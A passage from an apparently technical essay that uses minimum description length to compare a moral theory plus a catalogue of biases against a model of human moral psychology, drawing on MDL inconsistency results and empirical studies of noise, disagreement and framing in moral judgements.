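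Philosophers still dispute whether moral terms are "shapeless", meaning that the things they apply to share no pattern describable in non-moral terms. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, finds no compelling argument against shapelessness from Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that moral terms appear shapeless because of general factors not specific to evaluation. But the argument from learning is about how people use moral words, and the labels are a sample of that use, so it most directly supports the existence of a compact P. It supports a compact T only to the extent that people's usage follows T.

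### What a psychology contains

A model of moral psychology could be a long catalogue with an entry for each bias, or a few mechanisms that produce both the ordinary verdicts and the biases. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, proposes something close to the second. He compares moral judgement to language, where speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state. On his account, people are intuitive lawyers who analyse acts by intention, cause and harm, and two tacit rules explain their judgements in an indefinitely large class of trolley cases. The first is a prohibition on intentional battery, which roughly means deliberately harming another person's body without consent. The second is the principle of double effect, which can permit causing a harm as a side effect of doing good even though causing the same harm as a means would be wrong.

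Under these rules, the surgeon and the bystander act wrongly because they use someone's body as a means, while the driver and the captain may let one person die. The rules also permit a new case, in which a bystander turns the trolley onto a side track where it kills one person instead of five. Most people call that permissible too. The bias account in the running example, B, predicts that people will call it wrong, because the bystander kills by his own act. B would therefore need a longer rule to match the predictions of Mikhail's two rules.

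The two rules aren't a complete P, since neither explains why it is wrong to let a child drown to keep a suit dry, or to poison a dog. It is also hard to say how long double effect is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* discusses whether it is one principle or a collection of loosely related exceptions to a ban on causing grave harm. If it is a collection, L(P) has to include each exception. Mikhail's main rivals, Joshua Greene and his colleagues, explain the same intuitions by an interplay between inherited emotional responses and abstract reasoning, which would need a different set of clauses.

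### When a mechanism makes P the shorter description

Suppose people depart from T in six ways, and each takes 50 bits to state separately, so L(B|T) is 300 bits. If a single 120-bit mechanism produces all six, P gets shorter, but so does B, because Alice can send the same mechanism as an addition to T. A mechanism that produces only the biases therefore gives P no advantage.

P does better when the mechanism also produces the verdicts that agree with T. A 400-bit moral grammar might generate every label and agree with T nine times in ten only because harming people usually reduces welfare. T+B would still take 800 bits, since Alice has to state T and then correct it. P would take 400, because the grammar generates the labels without T.

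The lead P can gain in this way is limited, because B could always be an instruction to ignore T's verdict and use P instead. L(B|T) is therefore never much more than L(P), so T+B can exceed P by at most about L(T), which is 500 bits here. That is under two per cent of the 31,744 bits that T+B took in total at 100,000 labels.

If people roughly apply T, most of T will appear inside P. A model of people who care about total welfare has to specify what they count as welfare and how they compare totals. Suppose P repeats 450 of T's 500 bits, leaving out only a part that plays no role in how people judge, such as the requirement to do the best available act rather than merely a good one. Adding the six biases separately brings P to 750 bits, compared with 800 for T+B. The 1,500 bits in the earlier example are therefore plausible only if the psychology has little in common with T or is described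 inefficiently. With a well-written P, T+B is no longer 700 bits shorter, and the two are nearly equal in length.

Real moral theories and models of moral psychology seem to overlap. Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, applies Mikhail's research to claims implicit in Ross's theory and concludes that the results at least partly vindicate Ross. The more a moral theory resembles Ross's and a model of moral psychology resembles Mikhail's, the less a comparison of their lengths in bits can distinguish them.

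### Costs that cancel

Anyone applying T or P to the surgeon's case must know that people die without certain organs, that one death here prevents five, and that "secretly" implies the patient didn't agree. Stating all this from nothing might take millions of bits, but both hypotheses need it, so it doesn't affect the difference in their lengths.

Any reading that only one side needs still adds to that side's length. T requires information about who gains and who loses. Mikhail's rules also require information about what each person intended and whether a harm was a means or a side effect, which can be difficult to specify. The surgeon might insist that he intends only to remove the organs and would be delighted if the patient somehow survived. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the bits needed to deal with it count toward L(P). If T uses the ordinary notion of welfare,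 P probably needs that notion too and the bits cancel, but a special definition of welfare that ordinary people don't share adds only to L(T).

### The choice of language

All these lengths depend on Alice's language. Economists might design a language with a single symbol for "total welfare" and none for "battery", and lawyers might do the reverse.

The theory of description length limits the damage. Alice can send any message written in the lawyers' language to someone who knows only the economists' language, provided that she first sends a translator. The translator has the same length whatever the message, so

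L_economist(H) ≤ L_lawyer(H) + c

where c is the length of the translator. The same holds in the other direction with a constant of its own. The gap between two hypotheses can therefore shift by at most the sum of the two constants. If each translator takes 1,000 bits, a switch of language could move the gap by up to 2,000, far more than T+B's 700-bit lead. A fair test would use several reasonable languages and trust the ranking only if it came out the same in all of them.

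### Length given what the learner already knows

When a machine-learning system has already trained on other data, its world model, W, works like a large vocabulary it can use to describe T and P. The lengths that matter for what it learns next are therefore L(T|W) and L(P|W), which can be very different from the lengths of T and P for a learner that knows nothing.

A dispute from 2026 shows how easily people confuse the two. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that AI systems can learn human values only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a few narrow channels, so that values vary along few dimensions. It uses a formula from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning what someone values from demonstrations of expert behaviour:

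m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of dimensions, ε is the tolerated error, δ is the chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the expert looks. With ε at 0.1, δ at 0.05 and a horizon of about 100 steps, 1,000 dimensions require more than 20 billion demonstrations, and ten dimensions require about 120 million. The essay also cites a study of a language model in which four components reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training, and predicts that if values have about ten dimensions, the gains from asking people to compare pairs of options should tail off after roughly 150 comparisons.

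The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not a necessary one, so it can't show that values with 1,000 dimensions are impossible to learn. Fewer dimensions may still make learning easier. But a commenter under the essay made a more basic objection. A language model may well represent goodness as a single direction in its internal activity, and it probably has a single direction for "elephant" too. Yet one couldn't explain elephants to an alien by sending one 16-bit number, because the direction is useful only when the rest of the network already contains the concept.

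In reply, another commenter accepted the distinction and looked for an upper bound. Some decent approximation of goodness fits inside a model with eight billion parameters, which is 64 billion bits at one byte per parameter. Those bits also encode everything else the model learned, so this bound is far too high to help in a comparison over hundreds of bits. The small number of dimensions is best read as a claim about L(P|W). If W already supplies ten axes, ten weights at 6.6 bits each would describe how people trade them off.

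Evolution doesn't provide a much better upper bound. A question posted under *The Big Picture of Alignment (Talk Part 1)* summarises an argument that the genome is small, so whatever generates human values, apart from what people learn from their environment, can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a rough face detector. That exception matters a great deal because, as one critic of the bottleneck essay pointed out, a simple inborn reward system can still produce complicated values when people learn from a lifetime of complicated experience. The critic also noted that with unlimited computing power, a few bits would be enough to specify human values, since one could work them out from the laws of physics. Lengths like L(P) are therefore meaningful only for learners with realistic limits on computation.

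For a learner with a rich W, the shortest P may be a pointer. Suppose W can already compute about a million quantities, one of which is what a typical person would say about a case. Picking that one out takes 20 bits, and P doesn't have to describe recoil, battery or double effect. If the learner has also read moral philosophy, another 20 bits would pick out what a utilitarian would say, so T is also short. But adding six biases at 20 bits each brings T+B to 140 bits, compared with 20 for P.

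The pointer to people may be less simple than this. "What people say" could refer to readers of philosophy, people in another country, or paid labellers working quickly through short descriptions, and only the last would match the labels. If W models those labellers badly, P needs more bits for every label it mispredicts. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which describes itself as speculative, suggests why W might model people well. It proposes that human values are mostly linguistic concepts, which people learn largely through language. A system trained on enough human text would then learn both the theorist's concept of welfare and the ordinary person's use of "wrong" from that text. Both would take few bits to point to, so the choice between T with even noise and P would depend almost entirely on how predictable the mismatches are.

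## Which patterns of error let the theory win?

The location of the mismatches determines the saving per label, and so which hypothesis gives the shorter description. The examples below keep the earlier figures of 500 bits for T, 1,500 bits for P and, unless noted, one mismatch in ten labels.

### Mismatches spread evenly

With even noise, P saves no bits per label, so it stays 1,000 bits longer however many labels there are.

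P could come out ahead by luck, but an inequality in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) limits the chance of this. Suppose the labels follow T with even noise at a known rate. Any rival that Alice fixes in advance then has a chance of at most 2^(−K) of encoding the labels in at least K fewer bits than T plus errors. To do so, the rival must give those labels at least 2^K times their true probability, and its probabilities can't add up to more than one. P's chance of making up 1,000 bits by luck is therefore at most 2^(−1,000).

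Finding T among many candidates is harder. In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) note that with even noise MDL eventually settles on the right rule, but that no fixed number of labels is enough for every description language. For a rule with 10 per cent mismatches, they guarantee across all languages at once only that the learner's choice will err on at most about 18 per cent of new labels.

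Zhu and Srebro also exclude rules that disagree with more than half the labels. Without this restriction, a rule that reverses every verdict of T would encode the labels in as few bits as T does, because entropy is the same at an error rate of 0.9 as at 0.1.

### Labellers who say "wrong" too often

Some labellers may be quick to condemn. Suppose half the cases are permissible under T, and people label 18 per cent of these "wrong" but only 2 per cent of the others "permissible". The overall mismatch rate is still 10 per cent. A code with a separate error rate for each verdict uses the average of H(0.18) and H(0.02), or 0.411 bits per label, which is 0.058 fewer than a code with a single rate. If T were limited to a single rate, P would overtake it at about 17,200 labels.

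T doesn't have to, because Alice can give Bob the second rate. The rate takes about ½ log₂ n bits for n labels, like one of the weights in Ross's theory. At 10,000 labels, it takes 6.6 bits and saves about 580. It saves more than it takes once there are more than roughly 50 labels.

P is then 993 bits behind instead of 1,000. The gap shrinks by another 3.3 bits each time the number of labels grows a hundredfold, so in practice P never catches up.

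### Mismatches in close cases

People may also depart from T mainly where the options are nearly equal by T's standard. If T compares total welfare, it gives a margin as well as a verdict. Suppose the margin is one, two, three or four lives, equally often, and that the odds of a mismatch are 1 to 3 at a margin of one life and fall threefold with each further life. The mismatch rates are then 25, 10, 3.6 and 1.2 per cent, which average almost exactly 10 per cent. Grünwald and Langford describe this kind of conversion from margins to odds as the standard way to get probabilities from a rule with a numerical output.

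Using the margin saves 0.068 bits per label. P would therefore give a shorter description than T with even noise after about 14,700 labels, but T can again include the pattern by adding one parameter, the factor of three. P is in a weaker position here than with harsh labellers, because the margin that predicts these mismatches is a difference in total welfare, and a psychological model with no comparison of totals could not predict the pattern.

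This works only for a theory that grades its verdicts. An absolute ban on lying has no close cases, so Alice would have to add a measure of closeness and count its bits. The pattern also fails to explain the running example. The surgeon and the bystander each save four more lives than they take, so neither case is close under T, and the odds against a mismatch would be 81 to 1 in each.

### Features the theory ignores

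T's verdict doesn't depend on a case's wording or its position in a questionnaire. Suppose people reverse that verdict whenever the description names the victim, as one description in ten does. Every mismatch is then predictable, which saves the full 0.469 bits per label, and P overtakes T plus even noise at about 2,100 labels. In the earlier example, where mismatches were common but not certain in a fifth of the cases, the crossover came at 6,300 labels.

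T with even noise loses here, but T+B need not. A rule about victims' names might take 50 bits to state and would save that many after about 107 labels. Even a 300-bit bias account would save as many bits as it takes to state after 640 labels. As before, P is the shortest description only if B takes more than 1,000 bits.

Modeling a rarer bias saves fewer bits. If a bias affects only one case in a hundred but always causes an error there, modeling it saves 0.081 bits per label, and P needs about 12,400 labels before its total description is shorter than that of T with even noise.

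A learner can only use features recorded in its data. If people judge a case more harshly when it follows a shocking one, the order of the questions predicts some mismatches. If Alice shuffles the labels and doesn't record the original order, Bob can't use that pattern. To him the same mismatches look like even noise, and T is the shorter description however many labels there are.

### Random flips on top of a bias

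Real labellers also misread cases and press the wrong key. Suppose the bias about names still strikes in one case in ten, and that each label then has a 20 per cent chance of being flipped at random. In the named cases a flip restores T's verdict, so 80 per cent of those labels are mismatches. Elsewhere 20 per cent are. The overall rate is 26 per cent, and the saving is

H(0.26) − H(0.20) = 0.827 − 0.722 = 0.105 bits per label

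This moves the crossover from 2,100 labels to about 9,500, although the bias itself is as strong as before. Other flip rates give these results:

| Random flips | Labels that are mismatches | Saving per label | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 0.469 | 2,100 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.298 | 3,400 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.211 | 4,700 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.105 | 9,500 |
| 30% | 34% | 0.044 | 23,000 |
| 40% | 42% | 0.011 | 95,000 |

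Noise thus hides the bias and keeps T with even noise ahead for longer, while averaging several people's judgements exposes the bias and shortens that lead. If five people judge each case, each flipping 20 per cent of the time, and Alice sends only the majority label, the flip rate falls to 5.8 per cent. Even though mismatches drop from 26 to about 15 per cent of labels, the saving rises to 0.281 bits per label, so T with even noise loses to P after about 3,600 labels instead of 9,500. The bias remains because all five people share it. T+B and P both include the bias, so averaging helps them equally and doesn't decide between them.

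Averaging increases the number of judgements needed to expose a bias. Those 3,600 majority labels take nearly 18,000 individual judgements, whereas 9,500 would have been enough if each had been about a different case.

Majority voting can also erase a bias that moves fewer than half of the labellers. In the earlier example, 42 per cent of labels were mismatches in the cases that triggered a reaction. With 101 independent labellers per case, the majority would depart from T in only about 5 per cent of those cases, but it would do so in about 95 per cent if the mismatch rate were 58 per cent. Keeping the individual labels, or the share of people who said "wrong", avoids this distortion.

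### Many rare biases

Each bias that Alice states makes the remaining ones easier to justify, because a bias can explain fewer mismatches and still be worth stating when fewer mismatches remain. When mismatches occur at rate p, removing one saves about log₂((1 − p)/p) bits, which is 3.2 at 10 per cent and 6.6 at 1 per cent. A bias that takes 50 bits to state therefore has to explain about 16 mismatches when the rate is 10 per cent, but only about eight when it is 1 per cent.

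Suppose there are infinitely many biases. The most common affects 6.1 per cent of cases, the second a quarter as many, the third a ninth as many, and so on, for a total of 10 per cent. Each bias takes 50 bits to state and always causes an error where it applies. With 10,000 labels, nine biases are worth stating, and with a million, about 115 are. The number worth stating grows a little faster than the square root of the number of labels.

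One can leave a bias out of the catalogue and still believe it exists. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* makes the more general point that one can prefer a small model because it will predict reasonably well now, yet expect a larger one to do better once there is more data.

P can win under this pattern. At 10,000 labels, T takes 500 bits, its nine biases take 450, and the unstated biases, which the code treats as noise, take about 558, for a total of about 1,508 bits. If P were a 1,500-bit psychology that generated all the biases, it would take about as many bits as T and its catalogue at 10,000 labels. At a million labels, T and its catalogue would take about 12,700 bits, while P would still take 1,500. Alice should then send P's mechanism as her bias account, so that keeping T again adds at most roughly 500 bits. If no such mechanism exists, P also needs a catalogue, and T stays ahead.

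*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) uses description length to find patterns that characterise a classifier's mistakes. It treats the model that compresses the data most as the best. A researcher could look for biases in moral labels the same way, with T as the classifier.

### Biases that differ between groups

Suppose ten cultures share T but depart from it in different ways, and each culture's biases take 300 bits to describe. Alice sends T once and ten bias accounts, which takes 3,500 bits in total, while ten separate psychologies would take 15,000.

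P can also share part of its description across cultures, if people everywhere judge by the same mechanisms and differ only in how strongly each one operates. Alice could send one 1,500-bit psychology and then 20 settings for each culture. At 6.6 bits a setting, that is 132 bits per culture, compared with 300 for a separate bias account, so P would be shorter for six or more cultures. But the biases may also have a common structure. If Alice can describe them all once in 300 bits and then send 20 settings per culture, T+B takes 800 bits plus 132 per culture, which is 700 bits shorter than P for any number of cultures.

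All of this assumes that the cultures share T. If they disagree about whose welfare counts, part of the variation lies in the theory, and Alice has to send more than one version of it. She also needs enough labels from each culture. A 300-bit account of a culture's biases that saves 0.16 bits per label shortens the message only if the culture has more than about 1,900 labels. With fewer, she has to treat those biases as noise.

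Differences between individual labellers work the same way. Suppose one case in five has a feature that makes half the labellers reverse T's verdict every time, while the other half ignore it. If Bob knows which half each labeller belongs to, he can predict every mismatch, and the saving is 0.469 bits per label. If he doesn't, each label on those cases is a coin toss to him, so the saving falls to 0.269 bits and the crossover moves from 2,100 labels to about 3,700. Telling him which half each labeller belongs to takes about one bit per labeller, and this shortens the total message if each labeller judges more than about five cases.

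### Exceptions with no pattern

Some mismatches may be fixed facts about particular cases that no description shorter than a list captures. Listing 100 such exceptions among 1,000 cases takes 474 bits, and the list has to be added to both T and P, so the 1,000-bit gap between them stays the same.

A list of fixed exceptions can be distinguished from even noise only when each case has several labels, because an exception recurs each time someone judges the case and a random flip usually doesn't. If ten people label each of the 1,000 cases and all make the same exceptions, Alice can send the list once in 474 bits, while encoding the 10,000 labels with even noise would take 4,690 bits. Sending the list once shortens her message but gives no reason to prefer P.

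### When MDL keeps choosing a bad rule

So far Alice has fixed her hypotheses in advance. Grünwald and Langford proved that a learner that searches for its own hypotheses can pass over a good rule and endlessly choose one bad rule after another, each of which is right in easy cases and guesses in hard ones. The 2007 journal version of their paper shows how such labels could arise.

Every case has an infinite sequence of yes-or-no features, and each rule outputs the value of one of them. The good rule's feature differs from the label 20 per cent of the time in both easy and hard cases. All the other features match the label in easy cases and are independent coin tosses in hard ones.

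If 700 of 1,000 labels belong to hard cases, any particular bad rule fits them all with probability 2^(−700), so specifying one that does takes about 700 bits. Encoding the good rule's mismatches takes 722 bits, so the bad rule gives the shorter message once there are enough labels that smaller terms don't matter.

The easy moral cases would be ones like the poisoned dog, where every candidate psychology matches the labels. In the hard cases, none of the candidates would offer any real insight, but a learner with enough of them could always find one that fits by chance.

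The inequality that limited the chance of a rival beating T by luck doesn't apply here, because it holds only if the labels follow the hypothesis being compared with its rivals. The good rule with even noise is the best available hypothesis, but it isn't the true distribution, since the other features also carry information about the label.

Grünwald and Langford also give a version in which the good rule is the best possible predictor and the only false assumption is that its mismatches are evenly spread. The good rule is always right in easy cases and wrong in about 29 per cent of hard ones, so its overall error rate is still 20 per cent. A code with a single mismatch rate uses 722 bits per 1,000 labels, as before, and the bad rule wins again. As in the pattern where mismatches cluster in close cases, the remedy is to use separate rates for easy and hard cases, which works if Bob can tell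 which cases are hard. The good rule's mismatches then take about 604 bits, and it beats the bad rule by nearly 100 bits. A researcher should therefore check that T had separate mismatch rates for different verdicts and for close cases before concluding that a flexible psychology has beaten it.

Zhu and Srebro showed that if the best rule errs at rate q, the learner's error on new cases can approach 1 − 2^(−H(q)) but cannot exceed it in the long run. This limit is about 39 per cent when q is 20 per cent, and 28 per cent when q is 10 per cent. In their construction, each bad rule errs independently at some rate r in every case, so there is no division into easy and hard cases. A bad rule fits n labels with probability (1 − r)^n, and naming one that fits by chance takes −n log₂(1 − r) bits. MDL selects such a rule whenever that number is less than n·H(q).

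Letting the learner combine rules doesn't reliably solve the problem. Grünwald and Langford describe three rules, each of which is always right in a different third of cases. In any given case, the other two rules both give the same answer, chosen by a coin toss. Each rule therefore errs a third of the time and needs about 0.92 bits per label. Mixing the three with equal weight shortens the code to 0.79 bits per label but raises the error rate to a half, because the mixture follows the majority and so errs whenever the two guessing rules are wrong.

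### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and Langford concede that nobody is likely to meet their exact scenario in practice, but related failures occur in more ordinary settings. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted curves to points scattered around a flat line. About half the points had random errors and the rest lay exactly on the line, while the model used the same noise level everywhere. With 100 points, standard Bayesian inference produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly, although the perfect points ought to have made the problem easier. It did well when trained only on the noisy points. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* reports that the problem also arises with some real data. With a finite number of models, MDL eventually finds the best one, but until then it can choose very bad ones even when there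 are many labels.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the probability of the data to a power η, which they call the learning rate. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. In terms of code length, each bit used to encode the labels counts as only η bits, while the bits used to encode the hypothesis count in full. In the curve-fitting example, their method set η to about 0.4 and predicted well.

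The method, called SafeBayes, tries several values of the learning rate η and scores each one on how well it predicts successive data points. The score is the average from drawing one hypothesis at a time and predicting with it alone, rather than the score of all the hypotheses' blended prediction, because a blend can achieve a short code even when none of its members is good. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian means failed badly in the experiments. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did almost as well as standard inference, and sometimes better.

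Zhu and Srebro study an equivalent adjustment, multiplying the length of the hypothesis by a factor λ, which is the same as setting η to 1/λ. No fixed λ removes the problem entirely. The learner's error does approach that of the best rule if λ grows with the number of labels n, for instance in proportion to √n. But if λ grows as fast as n, the labels can have so little influence on the choice of hypothesis that the learner's error approaches one half.

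This adjustment delays the crossover between T and P. For the bias that always strikes in one case in ten, P overtakes T with even noise at 2,100 labels without the adjustment. A learning rate of 0.4 moves the crossover to about 5,300. Setting λ at √n moves it to 4.5 million, because the number of labels needed is then the square of the original figure. But λ only has to be proportional to √n. Zhu and Srebro's best setting also depends on the length of the rule the learner hopes to match, and for a 500-bit rule it puts the crossover at about 8,900. Grünwald and Langford's own safe alternative adds a penalty to each rule's error rate. The penalty depends on the rule's length and shrinks as the number of labels grows, and it puts the crossover at about 9,100.

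Even when T, B and P are fixed in advance, a narrow lead can be misleading, because none of them will describe real people exactly. Grünwald and van Ommen illustrate this with two hypotheses about a coin, one that it lands heads 20 per cent of the time and the other that it does so 80 per cent of the time. If the true figure is 80, the chance of preferring the wrong hypothesis after 50 tosses is about 2 in 100,000. If it is 60, the 80 per cent hypothesis is still the better one, but the chance of preferring the other is about 1 in 10.

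The table below lists the patterns without any down-weighting, with the crossover from T with even noise to P.

| Where the mismatches fall | Saving per label | Crossover | Shortest description with many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0 | none | T with even noise |
| Mostly where T says "permissible" | 0.058 | 17,200 | T with a second mismatch rate |
| Mostly in cases T finds close | 0.068 | 14,700 | T with one parameter for closeness |
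| Always where a feature T ignores is present | 0.469 | 2,100 | T+B if B takes under 1,000 bits, otherwise P |
| The same, with 20% random flips | 0.105 | 9,500 | T+B if B takes under 1,000 bits, otherwise P |
| In many rare patterns | up to 0.469 | 2,100 if P generates them all | P if one mechanism generates them all, otherwise T with a growing catalogue |
| Differently for two halves of the labellers | 0.269, or 0.469 if Bob knows who is in which half | 3,700 or 2,100 | T+B, unless P shares costs between groups and B can't |
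| In fixed exceptions with no pattern | 0 | none | T with a list of exceptions |

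## What patterns do mismatches in human moral judgements show?

The earlier examples used invented mismatch rates. Psychologists have measured real ones, but they usually compare people's judgements with one another, or with the same person's judgements on another day, rather than with a moral theory. These comparisons still give a minimum mismatch rate. If someone calls the same act wrong on Monday and permissible on Friday, one of the two labels is a mismatch whatever T is.

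### Asking the same person again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the larger of two experiments, 52 of the 82 people recruited gave enough answers to analyse. They departed from their own usual choice about 1 per cent of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three pairs that divided the group.

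Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. For sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can sacrifice some people to save others, Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants switched sides when asked again. If everyone gives their less usual answer with the same probability p, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so a 20 per cent switching rate means p is about 11 per cent.

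Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this inconsistency. In the larger kidney experiment, participants could change each choice when asked to confirm it, but did so less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers. On one of the divisive pairs, these took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual answers. Both research teams estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and found that people were least consistent when those weights put the two patients nearly level.

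Retest changes are therefore mostly noise, but the noise rate differs between pairs. Suppose half the labels in a set come from pairs like the three easy ones and half from pairs like the three divisive ones. A code with a separate rate for each kind of pair saves about 0.05 bits per label over a code with a single rate. This resembles the earlier pattern of mismatches in close cases, which T could include by adding one parameter. But that parameter helps only if the cases that are close under T are the ones people find close.

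Some of the change follows a pattern. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants used fewer features as the sessions went on, which a learner who knew the session number could partly predict. For others the changes looked random. People may also change less than they appear to. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs. But models fitted to a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89 per cent, so about half of the apparent change may come from fitting each model to only 60 answers.

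On one pair, participants departed from their usual choice 13.6 per cent of the time. Labels from a person who does this take about 0.57 bits each to encode, even if the code is given the person's usual choice. Neither T+B nor P can use fewer bits without information about the moment when the person answered. That information might include how the features were rearranged. If people favour whichever patient has the better value in the top row, a learner given the layout can predict some of the changes, and those changes count as bias instead of noise.

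### Disagreement between labellers

On the same pair, 53 per cent of all answers favoured one patient and 47 per cent the other, so a code that doesn't use the labeller's identity needs almost one bit per label. Using each person's usual choice reduces this by about 0.42 bits. The reduction is about 0.32 bits on the least evenly split of the three divisive pairs. In these cases, much of the disagreement comes from consistent differences between labellers.

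Alice has to send this knowledge to Bob, which adds bits to the message. One person's usual choice on one pair takes one bit, so sending it shortens the message only if that person judges the same pair at least three times. Few data sets include that many repeats. She could instead send each person's weights for the five features in the experiment. With 600 answers per person, the data determine each weight to about 4.6 bits, or 23 bits per person. If the weights predicted a person's choices as well as that person's past answers did, they would save more bits than they took to send after about 55 labels on evenly split pairs.

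People disagree more about some collections of cases than others. Nie, Zhang and colleagues, in *MoCa*, collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each of 62 moral stories from four psychology papers. For 29 of the stories, the share of "yes" answers was between 40 and 60 per cent. The original researchers wrote these stories to set moral considerations against each other, so everyday cases would probably divide people less. A single round of answers also can't show how much of an even split is stable disagreement and how much is people changing their minds from day to day.

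### Wording, order and omission

Some biases push most people in the same direction, unlike noise and stable disagreement. The best-known example is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which 600 people are expected to die. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first. In the first group, 72 per cent chose the certain option, compared with 22 per cent in the second.

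*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants in total. It measured the effect of wording with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average responses divided by the spread of responses within a group. When different people saw the two wordings, d was 0.50, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. The effect was about as large in students as in other people, and no smaller online than in the laboratory.

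The true effect is probably smaller than d = 0.50. Small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and many published results were right at the threshold of statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical missing studies to balance the distribution, d fell to 0.22, though that correction is only an estimate.

These averages don't show whether wording affects everyone a little or a few people a lot. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing different groups can't settle this, and they tested four kinds of framing effect by giving the same people both versions. If only some people are susceptible, part of the effect is labeller-specific.

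The order in which people see cases also affects their judgements. McDonald and colleagues trace research on this effect back to a 1996 study by Petrinovich and O'Neill, and several later studies have also found it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers on trolley cases in two studies, published in 2012 and 2015. The philosophers' judgements depended on order at least as much as those of other academics did. In the 2015 study, the effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue, or after a delay in which participants were encouraged to think about other ways of describing the case. Order effects are therefore a shared bias that expertise doesn't seem to remove.

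People also judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45, on a scale very close to Cohen's d. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true effect could be small or fairly large. The difference was larger when people judged morality and blame than when they decided what to do. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results.

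Some supposed biases look weaker on closer inspection. Many psychologists have claimed that feeling disgusted for an unrelated reason, such as a bad smell in the room, makes people's moral judgements harsher. Landy and Goodwin's 2015 meta-analysis, *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, estimated a small effect (d = 0.11), which disappeared after correction for publication bias. A catalogue of biases drawn from individual published experiments would therefore include some that don't help predict labels.

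### What a framing effect is worth in bits

Suppose half the labels come from cases worded one way and half from cases worded the other way, and that the mismatch rate is 40 per cent under the first wording and 60 per cent under the second. Without knowing the wording, Bob expects a mismatch half the time, and each label takes one bit. If he knows it, each label takes H(0.4) = H(0.6) = 0.971 bits. The saving is

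1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits per label

A 1,000-bit psychological model that explained only this effect would need about 34,000 labels before it shortened the total message.

The saving is so small because it scales with the square of the effect. If the two rates are ½ − ε and ½ + ε, the saving is approximately 2.9ε² bits. Halving the effect therefore cuts the saving to a quarter, so the model needs four times as many labels.

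To apply this to a value of d, one can use a standard approximation in which the odds of a given label under one wording are exp(πd/√3) times the odds under the other. Rates of 40 and 60 per cent correspond to a d of about 0.45, the same size as the average omission effect. The table applies the conversion to the other effects, assuming each shifts the mismatch rate symmetrically around one half. For the disease problem, it uses the shares of people who chose the certain option.

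| Effect | Size | Saving per label (bits) | Labels needed to repay 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated disgust, before correction | d = 0.11 | 0.002 | 560,000 |
| Wording, after correction | d = 0.22 | 0.007 | 140,000 |
| Harmful act or harmful omission | 0.45 | 0.029 | 34,000 |
| Wording, before correction | d = 0.50 | 0.036 | 28,000 |
| Wording in the original disease problem | 72% and 22% | 0.19 | 5,300 |

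These savings are on the high side, because a given effect saves the most bits when labels are evenly split. If the mismatch rate averages 10 per cent, the same odds ratio gives rates of about 6.5 and 13.5 per cent for the two wordings, and knowing the wording saves only 0.01 bits per label. The 1,000-bit model then needs about 100,000 labels to save as many bits as it takes to describe.

A bias can therefore be well established even though modelling it shortens the code very little. McDonald and colleagues' corrected estimate is statistically very secure (p < 0.0001), but an experiment can detect a shift in an average that is too small to help much in predicting any individual label. In the kidney experiment, knowing who was answering saved up to 0.42 bits per label, about 60 times as much as knowing the wording would save at the corrected effect size.

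This mainly counts against long explanations of single biases. Alice needs only about 17 bits to state that mismatches are more common under one wording, using the earlier figures for naming a feature from a shared list and giving its strength. If the mismatch rates under the two wordings are 40 and 60 per cent, that statement shortens the message after roughly 600 labels. A 1,000-bit psychology would need about 34,000 labels if it explained only this effect, but about 3,400 if it explained ten unrelated effects of the same size, because their savings roughly add up. Many experiments collect fewer than 3,400 labels, but the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, collected millions of choices.

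### One theory's bias is another's principle

As in the surgeon example, the theory determines which labels are mismatches. Judging harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions departs from utilitarianism, but it fits the views of many deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.

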